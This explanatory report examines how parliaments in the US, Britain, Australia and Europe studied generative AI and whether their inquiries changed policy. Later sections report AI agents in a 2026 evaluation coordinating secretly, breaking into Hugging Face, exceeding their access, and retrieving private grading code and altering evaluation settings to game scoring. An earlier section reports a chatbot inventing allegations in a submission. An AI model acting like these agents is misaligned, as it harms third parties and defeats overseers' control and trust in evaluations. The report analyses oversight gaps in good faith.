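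European parliaments have much smaller offices. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) consists of researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who work under contract to the parliament. The Bundestag's education and research committee asked for a study of ChatGPT and discussed it in public with experts on 26 April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release. The study explained how language models work and where they fail, and considered their possible effects on education and research. TAB's full projects usually take much longer.

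Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for both Houses and has outside experts review them before publication. It published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on the policy questions a month later. By then the Commons science committee had already produced its interim report, and the Lords committee had nearly finished.

In France, members of parliament study the technology themselves through the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices, which has 18 deputies and 18 senators, supported by officials from both chambers. Its report on generative AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, appeared in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. A deputy from the far-right National Rally wrote it with a conservative senator and a Socialist senator. They agreed on 18 recommendations, including making the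 United Nations responsible for governing AI worldwide.

| Office | Approximate staff and money | Early work on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| GAO (US) | Over 3,000 staff and $812 million a year for all subjects; more than 100 in the science team | June 2023 |
| Congressional Research Service (US) | About 600 staff and $136 million a year for all subjects | February 2023 |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | About 140 staff and $22 million when it closed in 1995 | None |
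| TAB (Germany) | About a dozen researchers and €2 million a year | April 2023 |
| POST (Britain) | A small permanent team, plus doctoral students on placements | December 2023 |
| Parliamentary office (France) | 36 members of parliament and a few officials | November 2024 |

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, since the two large American bodies cover subjects as varied as farm subsidies and fighter jets. Still, they suggest that a parliament can get a competent early account of a new technology cheaply. TAB's study came out before the GAO's first paper, and the French members took the longest but were the only ones to agree on recommendations across party lines. A larger staff helps more with later work, such as surveying 11 agencies or returning to the subject every few months.

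Funding for this kind of work is not secure even in Washington. In 2025 House members proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though Congress eventually kept it level.

Universities also train legislators' staff. In 2026 Stanford held another of its AI boot camps for people who work in Congress. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomed them to "the heart of Silicon Valley".

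### The submission with invented scandals

Most parliamentary research offices have their work reviewed before publication, but committees publish much of what outsiders send them without checking it. The Australian Parliament's *Ethics and Professional Accountability* records that a joint committee opened an inquiry in June 2023 into misconduct at the country's big accounting and consulting firms. The inquiry was not about AI, but one of four academics who sent it a submission, the accounting professor James Guthrie, had used Google's chatbot Bard for part of the research.

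Bard generated false allegations that KPMG partners had resigned over wage theft at the 7-Eleven chain, and that the liquidators of the builder Probuild were suing Deloitte over its audit, though Deloitte had never audited Probuild. Guthrie took responsibility, and the group "unreservedly apologised", according to Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal*. The Australian Parliament's *Media Releases* lists a statement the committee issued on 3 November about the use of AI in submissions.

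Parliament had published the submission under parliamentary privilege, which protects what people tell a committee from defamation claims, so the firms could not sue. Senator Richard Colbeck told a Senate estimates hearing that nobody noticed the errors until one of the accused firms complained. He said committee staff had a "clearly limited" capacity to check such things, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Senate, said the contents had seemed plausible. The parts the academics had written without AI were sound, which made the invented ones harder to spot.

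Pye hoped that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant might lead to a way of flagging AI-written passages. He also warned against rejecting them automatically, because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to write to Parliament. His caution seems right, because the submission was a problem for being false. A detector would also have flagged accurate text written by a chatbot, and it would have missed the mistakes people make unaided.

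This error came to light because the false accusations were against large firms that read what people say about them. Nobody would have had the same reason to complain if a chatbot had invented a safety study or misdescribed how a model works, and a committee on AI receives plenty of claims about both subjects. The problem continued after 2023. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports that a later Senate inquiry, into misinformation about climate and energy, found AI-generated fake content in some of its 247 written submissions.

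### Do only the companies know enough?

The case for listening mainly to companies is practical. Companies have the models, the computing power to study them, and test results from unreleased systems that academics cannot examine. Dario Amodei's evidence on biological weapons, for example, came from his own company's research, and no academic could have supplied it.

Casper and colleagues argue against deferring to AI companies, which publish what suits them. Much of the other evidence is not independent either. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most computer science academics have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Inviting a professor instead of an executive therefore does not guarantee independent evidence. A 2024 article calling for "evidence-based"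 AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta.

Casper and colleagues compare demands for more proof before regulating AI to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress it had no need to act before the evidence on smoking was in. The comparison fits lobbyists who ask legislators to wait, but it fits Altman much less well, since he was asking senators to act in 2023.

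Some critics think deference also affects which subjects come up. Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence at an Australian women's organisation, complained in October 2026 that members of a parliamentary committee on AI had given companies "free rein to advertise". She was more worried, according to The Point's *AI Select Committee*, that they had not asked about existing harms, such as fake sexual images of real women and AI-generated child abuse material. This is an advocate's view of one committee. By contrast, the US Senate heard from bereaved parents in 2025, and in June 2026 its Banking Committee heard from Sarah Myers West, a prominent critic of the industry, at a hearing on "American Dominance" in AI (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

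Both sides have a point because they are mostly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Only OpenAI could tell senators which records it kept of its training data. But it had no special authority on whether Congress needed a licensing agency, and IBM, another AI company, gave a different answer at the same hearing. Legislators have to rely on companies for facts about unreleased models, but they can reject the companies' advice on how to act on those facts.

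Independent staff would help most where companies contradict one another about something outsiders can check. Altman and Amodei, for example, disagreed with Dally of Nvidia about whether the chip supply was a chokepoint. An analyst could have gone through the manufacturers' sales and production figures and told senators who was closer to the truth. But senators could learn what OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model had done in testing only from the company or from an employee willing to tell them, such as William Saunders.

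## Did the inquiries and hearings change government policy?

Legislators in Britain, Australia and the United States seldom got their governments to act on AI just by publishing a report or questioning a witness. Governments adopted some ideas from inquiries, but mostly ones they already liked. Elections, changes of minister and accidents with AI systems explain more of what happened to policy after 2022.

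### Why influence is hard to prove

The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park shows how hard it is to trace a policy back to a committee. In 2018 the House of Lords AI committee suggested that Britain hold a global AI summit by the end of 2019, but none took place. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead one. Sunak announced the summit the next month. The government seems to have acted because of ChatGPT and that meeting rather than the committee's suggestion.

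Committees sometimes recommend what the government is already considering. In May 2024 the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to pass an AI law. Three months earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* had examined the case for new duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems.

Ministers may also use a committee's idea without crediting the committee, accept a recommendation and then do nothing, or reject one and quietly carry it out later.

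### How often do governments say yes?

In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, political scientists at University College London, tried to measure the influence of seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. For each recommendation aimed at central government, they recorded the size of the proposed change and whether the government's response accepted it. They then checked what the government had done. They also interviewed 56 people, including committee members, clerks and civil servants, because they knew that counting would miss some kinds of influence.

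The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and implemented around 44 per cent of those whose outcome the researchers could measure. The second figure can be higher because it covers a different set of recommendations, and because governments sometimes adopt ideas they first rejected. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for major changes also succeeded.

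A committee can get a larger share of its recommendations accepted by asking for weaker action. *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament* applied a version of Russell and Benton's method to 20 inquiries into how existing laws were working, which produced 504 recommendations. The government was more likely to reject recommendations that called for stronger action, and committees mostly asked for weaker action.

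Russell and Benton also described seven kinds of influence that a count of recommendations misses. Committees contribute to public debate, bring evidence together, draw attention to neglected issues, and help settle disputes between parts of government. They also hold officials and outside bodies to account and expose bad practice. The seventh is fear, which makes officials more careful because a committee might ask them to explain themselves. Fear may be the most useful of the seven, but it is the hardest to detect because it prevents the mistakes that a committee would have investigated.

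### Testing the method on one AI report

The Labour government replied to the science committee's May 2024 report in January 2025. The report ends with 62 numbered items, of which about 32 are requests to the government. About 25 others are conclusions, such as praise for AISI, and five are mainly for regulators or for companies that use AI. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, counts all 62 as recommendations and writes that the government answered each one.

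The table sorts the 13 requests with the clearest replies in Whittaker's summary and two others, *Governance of AI* by the law firm Wiggin and *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

| Result | What the committee wanted | What the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Be ready to pass an AI law | A law was needed, and a consultation would follow "shortly" |
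| Accepted | Encourage safe use of AI in public services | It would expand i.AI, its in-house team of AI specialists |
| Accepted | Help AISI to recruit the people it needs | It would strengthen AISI by giving it a basis in law |
| Accepted | Continue international work on AI | It would stay closely engaged with other countries |
| Partly accepted | Give regulators more money, in amounts agreed with them | It would fund regulators' AI skills |
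| Partly accepted | Help regulators to deal with overlapping duties | A new Regulatory Innovation Office would encourage them to work together |
| Partly accepted | List every i.AI pilot project | Some were on i.AI's website, but there were too many to list them all |
| Partly accepted | Make all public bodies sponsored by departments record their use of algorithms | Central departments and about 85 other bodies were the priority |
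| Deferred | Publish a review of gaps in regulators' powers | Existing regulators were best placed to apply the rules |
| Deferred | Settle the copyright dispute | A separate consultation was under way |
| Deferred | Commission a review of AI's effects on jobs and skills | Other bodies were already looking at the labour market |
| Rejected | Name the models AISI had tested before release, and the results | Many details were commercially sensitive |
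| Rejected | Name the models AISI could not get, and any company that refused | The same |

The government accepted four of the 13 requests outright (31 per cent) and another four in part, for a total of eight (62 per cent). Russell and Benton's benchmark of 40 per cent falls between the two, so the committee did about as well as British committees usually do.

The government accepted four requests, all for things it was already doing or intended to do. One was for binding rules on the most powerful models, which Labour had promised in its election manifesto, so the committee can take little credit for that acceptance.

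The two rejections are more surprising, because Russell and Benton found that governments were more likely to accept requests to disclose information. The committee asked only for a list, not for money or a new law. But AISI depended on voluntary access, and a company that expected ministers to publish its test results might have stopped cooperating. The government had a practical reason to refuse, but the refusal left members unable to check whether voluntary access was working.

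One report can't show how well AI inquiries do in general, and the three summaries may give more space to the more newsworthy replies. Another reader might also classify a few rows differently. The change of government matters more than these limits. Ministers can accept criticism of their predecessors without political damage, so a Conservative government would probably have accepted less. Labour also had no particular reason to favour a report from an inquiry chaired by a Conservative.

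The government took up some of what the committee wanted, but in response to a separate review by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The committee had asked for details of public computing power for researchers and for a national bank of public data. Three days after replying to the committee, the government published its response to Clifford, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). A year later, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, ministers said they had completed 38 of the plan's 50 actions, and pointed to more free computing power for researchers and work on a National Data Library. Clifford had given evidence to the committee in 2023, so either could have influenced the other.

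### The Lords and the copyright opt-out

Peers had more success with copyright, but it took two years and required a bill. In February 2024 the Lords communications committee told ministers not to wait for the courts to decide whether AI companies could train models on protected work without permission. Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, replied in April with a polite letter and a formal response. The committee wrote back because it thought the response was weak on copyright. TechRadar's *LLM copyright and IP theft "de facto endorsed" by UK government* reports the committee's complaint that the government's inaction amounted to endorsing infringement.

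Labour's first proposal was further from what the committee wanted. In late 2024 the new government held a consultation in which its preferred option was to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that the burden would fall on them. An illustrator, for example, would have to find and use an opt-out for every picture. According to the government's progress statement of December 2025, only 3 per cent of people who answered its online survey supported the preferred option.

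In January 2025, against the government's wishes, peers added copyright protections to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. Two days later Lord Vallance, the science minister, told them the votes showed "the intensity of noble Lords' passion", according to Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025). The Commons removed the protections. That spring Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent peer, led several more attempts to make AI developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords repeatedly defeated the government, but the Commons reversed each defeat.

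The peers eventually gave way, but the resulting Act required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an economic assessment, within nine months. Ministers published both on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. They no longer preferred the opt-out. In May, SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traced the change from the consultation, through opposition from the creative industries, to the duty in the Act.

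The same month, the government replied to a new report on AI and copyright by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026). In the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), its chair, Baroness Keeley, said she was pleased that the reply confirmed what ministers had said in March, and called the opt-out "unworkable".

The government announced its new position before it replied to the 2026 report, and the creative industries' campaign explains the change better than the report does. Anyone counting accepted recommendations would probably still record it as a success for the report. The Lords kept the bill from passing quietly and set a date by which ministers had to say something. They did not win disclosure rules or a licensing scheme, and the original dispute remains unsettled even though the government dropped its preference.

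### Why Britain's promised law did not arrive

A government may accept a recommendation and then do little about it, as the law on the most powerful models shows. Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025, but it did not appear that spring. In mid-2025, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had not delivered the law it had promised.

Ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. In 2023, as the opposition's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle had called for binding rules for AI companies. A year later he was technology secretary and responsible for attracting those companies. He spoke of dealing with them with "a sense of humility", because they were spending more on innovation than the British state. The committee had not changed its advice in the meantime.

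Concern about particular AI systems revived the subject in 2026. In May an MP asked whether the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because of the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model. The minister replied that the bill already covered data centres and that the government would keep the matter "under review", according to Westminster Brief. Over the summer AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other organisations' systems. On 12 October the government announced a set of protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

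The same month, the government proposed a new clause for the cyber bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion. The clause would also address a gap the science committee found in 2024, when it could not establish whether companies were letting AISI test their unreleased models.

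The incidents explain this change better than the committee's report does. Ministers had already had two years to consider the report, but in May they were still offering only to keep the bill under review. By October they wanted inspection powers. The inquiries may have helped in a smaller way, because officials in a hurry could use public evidence about the shortcomings of voluntary access.

Ministers disagreed on how far to go. Days before the October announcement, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to decide how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover.

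In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law. Besides the missing power to access models, they included compulsory reporting of incidents, independent checks on companies' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers, and a power to stop a dangerous system. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied indirectly by rejecting a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to new models if it regulated alone, since companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of them.

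The warning is plausible, because a company could delay a British release to avoid a test. But acting on it would give companies a veto over British law, and the government's own clause would let officials test models made abroad. Perhaps ministers think companies would tolerate occasional inspections but not a compulsory test before every release. But Reynolds's argument would also have applied in July 2024, when Labour was promising binding rules.

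### Australia's guardrails

In Australia, the government proposed strong rules before the Senate committee recommended them. In January 2024, two months before the Senate set up its AI committee, the government said it would consider compulsory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. On 5 September Ed Husic, the industry minister, published a proposal for ten "mandatory guardrails". These would have required organisations that developed or used high-risk AI to test their systems, manage risks, keep records, allow human control, and tell people when AI was making decisions about them.

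Husic said the government could put the guardrails into law by amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that changed the others, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. The Senate committee's majority backed the single act in November. The hearings could therefore have influenced which option the government picked, but not its decision to propose guardrails.

The government enacted none of the three. Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Tim Ayres then replaced Husic as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws were sufficient. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, left the guardrails out. The government chose instead to rely on existing laws and regulators, voluntary guidance for companies and a new AI safety institute, for which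 it set aside A$29.9 million.

The Labor government's position ended up closer to that of the dissenting Coalition senators, who wanted a new law only as a last resort, than to the report of the committee that a Labor senator had chaired. The most likely reasons are the change of minister and the Productivity Commission's advice. The government also wanted investment in data centres and faster productivity growth, and a broad AI law was unlikely to help with either in the short run.

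The safety institute is also hard to attribute to the Senate inquiry. Senator David Pocock asked for a national AI safety centre in his comments on the report, but six months earlier, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Australia had joined other governments in supporting cooperation between such institutes. Britain and the United States each had one by then.

Timing can also make a hearing look more influential than it was. On 12 September 2024, the day after Meta admitted to senators that it had trained its AI on Australians' public posts, the Australian government introduced a privacy bill. The bill provided for a children's online privacy code and required organisations to disclose when they used computers to make important decisions about people. The hearing did not prompt the bill, because the government had been working on the changes since a review of the privacy law that ended in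 early 2023. But it may have made it harder for opponents to argue that the changes were unnecessary.

The government did not answer the Senate committee until April 2026, four months after the National AI Plan. By then, its reply could do little more than explain existing policy.

### The White House and the states

Much of American policy on frontier AI in 2023 and 2024 came from the president. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful new systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The Senate hearings that year may have added to the pressure, but the White House had begun to act before they started. It called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May, twelve days before Sam Altman first testified.

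Congress did not turn Biden's executive order on AI into law, despite two years of hearings. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended. Donald Trump was therefore able to revoke the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The clearest federal law on generative AI, the Take It Down Act, was much narrower. Trump signed it in May 2025. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Victims helped to persuade members by telling their stories in public, including at a hearing that Senator Ted Cruz held in Dallas in June 2024. Cruz had already introduced the bill, and Melania Trump later supported it. The hearing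 probably helped, but nearly everyone could support this bill, so persuading Congress to pass it was easier than persuading it to license AI companies.

Congress had to decide whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. Three days later, Republicans in the House of Representatives published a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The R Street Institute had argued for such a pause a year earlier, so the idea did not come from the hearing, but the hearing let companies make the case for it in public.

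The House passed the budget bill with the ban in it. In the Senate, Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and left room for laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn agreed, then withdrew. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis casting the only vote to keep it.

The vote count overstates the opposition to the ban, because supporters such as Cruz voted against it once it was clearly going to lose. But enough Republicans had objected to defeat it, and their states' interests explain those objections better than anything said in the 2023 hearings. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to defend their own laws. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, had questioned Altman about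 Nashville's songwriters a year earlier, so her questions and her vote probably both came from representing a state with a large music industry.

After the defeat, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a national law that would override them. Meanwhile, states had continued to legislate. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No US committee had persuaded Congress to require as much.

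Hearings had a more visible effect on chatbots for children. Six weeks after bereaved parents testified in September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI, one of the companies the parents had sued, announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is an example of the fear Russell and Benton describe, in this case felt by a company. But Character.AI also faced several lawsuits, and five days before the parents testified, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had demanded information from it and six other companies.

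Republicans and Democrats held talks on AI in September 2026, after incidents with AI agents that summer had given members of both parties a more recent reason to act than the 2023 testimony. The talks do not appear to have produced a general AI law by early December. Companies were still subject to a mixture of state laws, narrow federal laws and presidential orders.

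## Can a legislature find out what happens inside a frontier AI company?

In 2026 legislators could learn roughly as much as a company, its former staff or the people it had harmed chose to tell them. The clearest test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

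METR published these findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR could hardly have described the agents' messages and motives without records that only OpenAI held, so its account depended on OpenAI granting access voluntarily. The Commons science committee did not write to a minister about the incident until September.

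Hugging Face was the victim, so someone outside OpenAI had a reason to notice and complain. Other events that month had no outside witness. *AI #195* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI account of five agents that ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. If the agents had done only that, legislators would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

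### Letters to a minister and a testing body

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September with four questions about the break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what it meant for Britain's AI safety framework, which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave Narayan two weeks to reply and said she would publish the answer.

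A minister can fairly be expected to answer all of these questions, but the answers would not have revealed anything new about what went wrong at OpenAI. Onwurah's one-sentence account of the attack drew on what "has been widely reported" and mentioned "several" agents, though METR had counted about 700 the month before. A few misbehaving agents could be a glitch, but hundreds acting together suggest that the company's containment and monitoring both failed. A member who knew the figure might have asked how long OpenAI took to notice.

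The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who knew the government very well and had told the science committee in 2023 that developers would let governments test their models. He had now taken what Onwurah called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research with public money. She asked what assessment of the conflict of interest had taken place, and whether the government thought any conflict could be too serious to manage by having Clifford sit out certain decisions. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic through ARIA.

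The Commons business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, struggled to get a meeting even with a British public body. It needed to hear from the AI Security Institute (AISI) for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and asked in July to meet. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne demanded a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

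AISI's staff may have been busy with problems caused by AI agents that summer. But AISI is the only British public body with long experience of testing these models from the inside, so a committee that cannot meet with it has few alternatives.

Byrne also wrote to Narayan on 16 September and got an answer within a week. Narayan confirmed that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in *The Times*, which he enclosed. He left every option on regulation open.

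### Invited, not summoned

On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A newspaper article, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026), described the letters as a summons, but the committee's own announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), used the word "inviting". All four companies were on the witness list for 13 October, so the committee did not have to test the limits of its powers.

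The announcement included some questions that members might ask. Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require it? Would companies accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing? What would stop competition from driving safety standards down?

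A company's on-record answer to the reporting question is useful because members can quote it when a bill arrives. But all the questions were about rules. Australia's senators had done better with Meta by asking about the company's own conduct. Members could similarly have asked OpenAI who first noticed the agents' messages, when, and what that person did next.

### Three panels in one afternoon

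The hearing had three panels, starting an hour apart, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI. Company representatives came next, then officials. The order was sensible because members could question the companies about the insiders' claims soon after hearing them. In the US Senate, former employees had testified more than a year after the executives.

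Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe it would not behave responsibly as it built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually everything. He also said he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had blocked the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler said there had been resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

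The unpublished research was a better lead than the judgement about risk, which got the headline. A committee can ask OpenAI for a list of safety studies that the company decided not to publish, with dates and reasons. OpenAI could refuse, but it would be refusing a specific request.

The evidence was also old. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and Adler at the end of that year, so neither was there when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee had considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity, but this was second-hand. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which might find more work if standards became compulsory.

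A more recent insider may have been available. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, who had publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Coxon was not on the committee's list of witnesses for the hearing.

The companies sent people who deal with governments. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI and Rob Sherman of Meta all had "policy" in their job titles, and Owen Larter was a senior director at Google DeepMind. None was listed as running a safety or security team. They were well placed to give their companies' views on mandatory testing, which the committee had said it might ask about, but less able to explain how 1,200 agents in a test came to share a message board. The four companies had an hour between them, or about 15 minutes each, including questions.

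Byrne said afterwards that the hearing had shown "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Part of their disagreement was already known, because in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and Meta had refused. But at the hearing, all four had to state their positions in the same room, to people who might write the rules.

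De Zoete, who had been hard to meet in the summer, appeared on the last panel with Cat Little, the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a senior official in the business department. Byrne said officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The day before, Narayan had told the House that the government was considering changes to its cyber security bill, and the Cabinet Office had announced protective measures.

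The two positions are compatible, since a government can announce some measures while still arguing about a law. Still, the admission was plainer than most of what ministers had said in two years of written answers. It came from civil servants, who can describe where a decision stands but cannot make it. The public learned of it through a press statement from the chair, who had just opened a major inquiry and had reason to make its first day sound dramatic.

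### Ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members were from the governing Labour Party, so the government could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee wrote that agents had recently damaged public trust by breaking out of test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards. It listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The last column of this table shows what each gap would have meant for the July break-in.

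| Gap | What it means in practice | Relevance to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Each company sets its own limits | OpenAI alone decided how risky its test could be |
| No statutory power to access models | AISI tests what companies let it test | AISI could not insist on examining the agents |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to trust companies' reports | METR investigated, but British law did not require it |
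| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | A company's own tests escape the rules | The closest match, since the agents were in a test |
| No safety evidence required before release | A company can release a model without proving it safe | Slight, because the harm came from a test |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Companies choose whom to tell | No British AI rule obliged OpenAI to report |
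| No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment | The government can only ask | Slight, unless the power also covers tests |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded | None |
| Weak liability and redress | Victims depend on general law | Important to anyone the agents harmed |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff who speak up risk their careers | Important if staff knew more than OpenAI published |

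### Access to models

At present AISI asks a company for a model, and the company decides which version to supply, how early and for how long. AISI then tests it and reports to ministers. The company can refuse at any stage, as the science committee suspected some had done in 2024. The new report repeated the concern that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

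The clause the government proposed for the cyber bill in October would close much of this gap by letting officials inspect companies and test their systems, but it would not by itself help Parliament. Ministers already know which models AISI has tested, and in January 2025 they refused to give members a list. If the law gave AISI more access without requiring it to report to a committee, MPs might learn nothing of what it told ministers.

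Parliament already oversees secret work through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses and can see secret material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The prime minister sees its reports first and can have passages removed if they would harm the agencies' work. Ministers can also withhold some material from the committee, and other MPs and peers have to trust its judgement. But its members know far more about the agencies than any parliamentary committee knows about AISI's results, so secrecy alone does not explain why AISI reports so little to Parliament.

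### Reporting incidents

Compulsory reporting requires a definition of an incident, which is difficult to write. The committee's questions to companies had suggested a broad one, covering deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and evidence of failing human control. California's law of September 2025 is narrower. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It counts a model's deception of its developer only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

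Under that wording, it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. Nobody was injured, and the agents were in a test, though not one meant to provoke a break-in. The broad definition would easily have covered it, but models often try to get around restrictions, and an office that received every example could miss the serious ones. A sensible compromise would be to require a report whenever an AI system acts without permission on somebody else's computers, even if it does no damage.

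Companies in California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may pass them to the state legislature. Members of Britain's Parliament have no equivalent way to receive company reports.

### The power to stop

If AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the company can still release it. The committee called for action on this, noting that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a response when public and company assessments differ. A power to stop releases would work only if several of the other gaps were filled first. Officials would need access to the model, some evidence about its safety and a definition of unacceptable risk, or a court might overturn their decision.

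The power would also apply only within Britain. Britain could keep a model off its own market but could not stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training or testing it, and agents that escape from a test can reach British computers over the internet. Officials could also be too strict, for example by delaying a model that would have helped British firms find holes in their own security.

The July break-in best fits a gap that has attracted less attention than these three, the lack of rules for risky AI experiments. The attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule requiring companies to test models before release would have required more of the activity that went wrong. Britain regulates dangerous experiments in other fields. Laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive before they do risky work on genetically modified organisms, and its inspectors can visit. Canada's abandoned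 bill had excluded research and development altogether.

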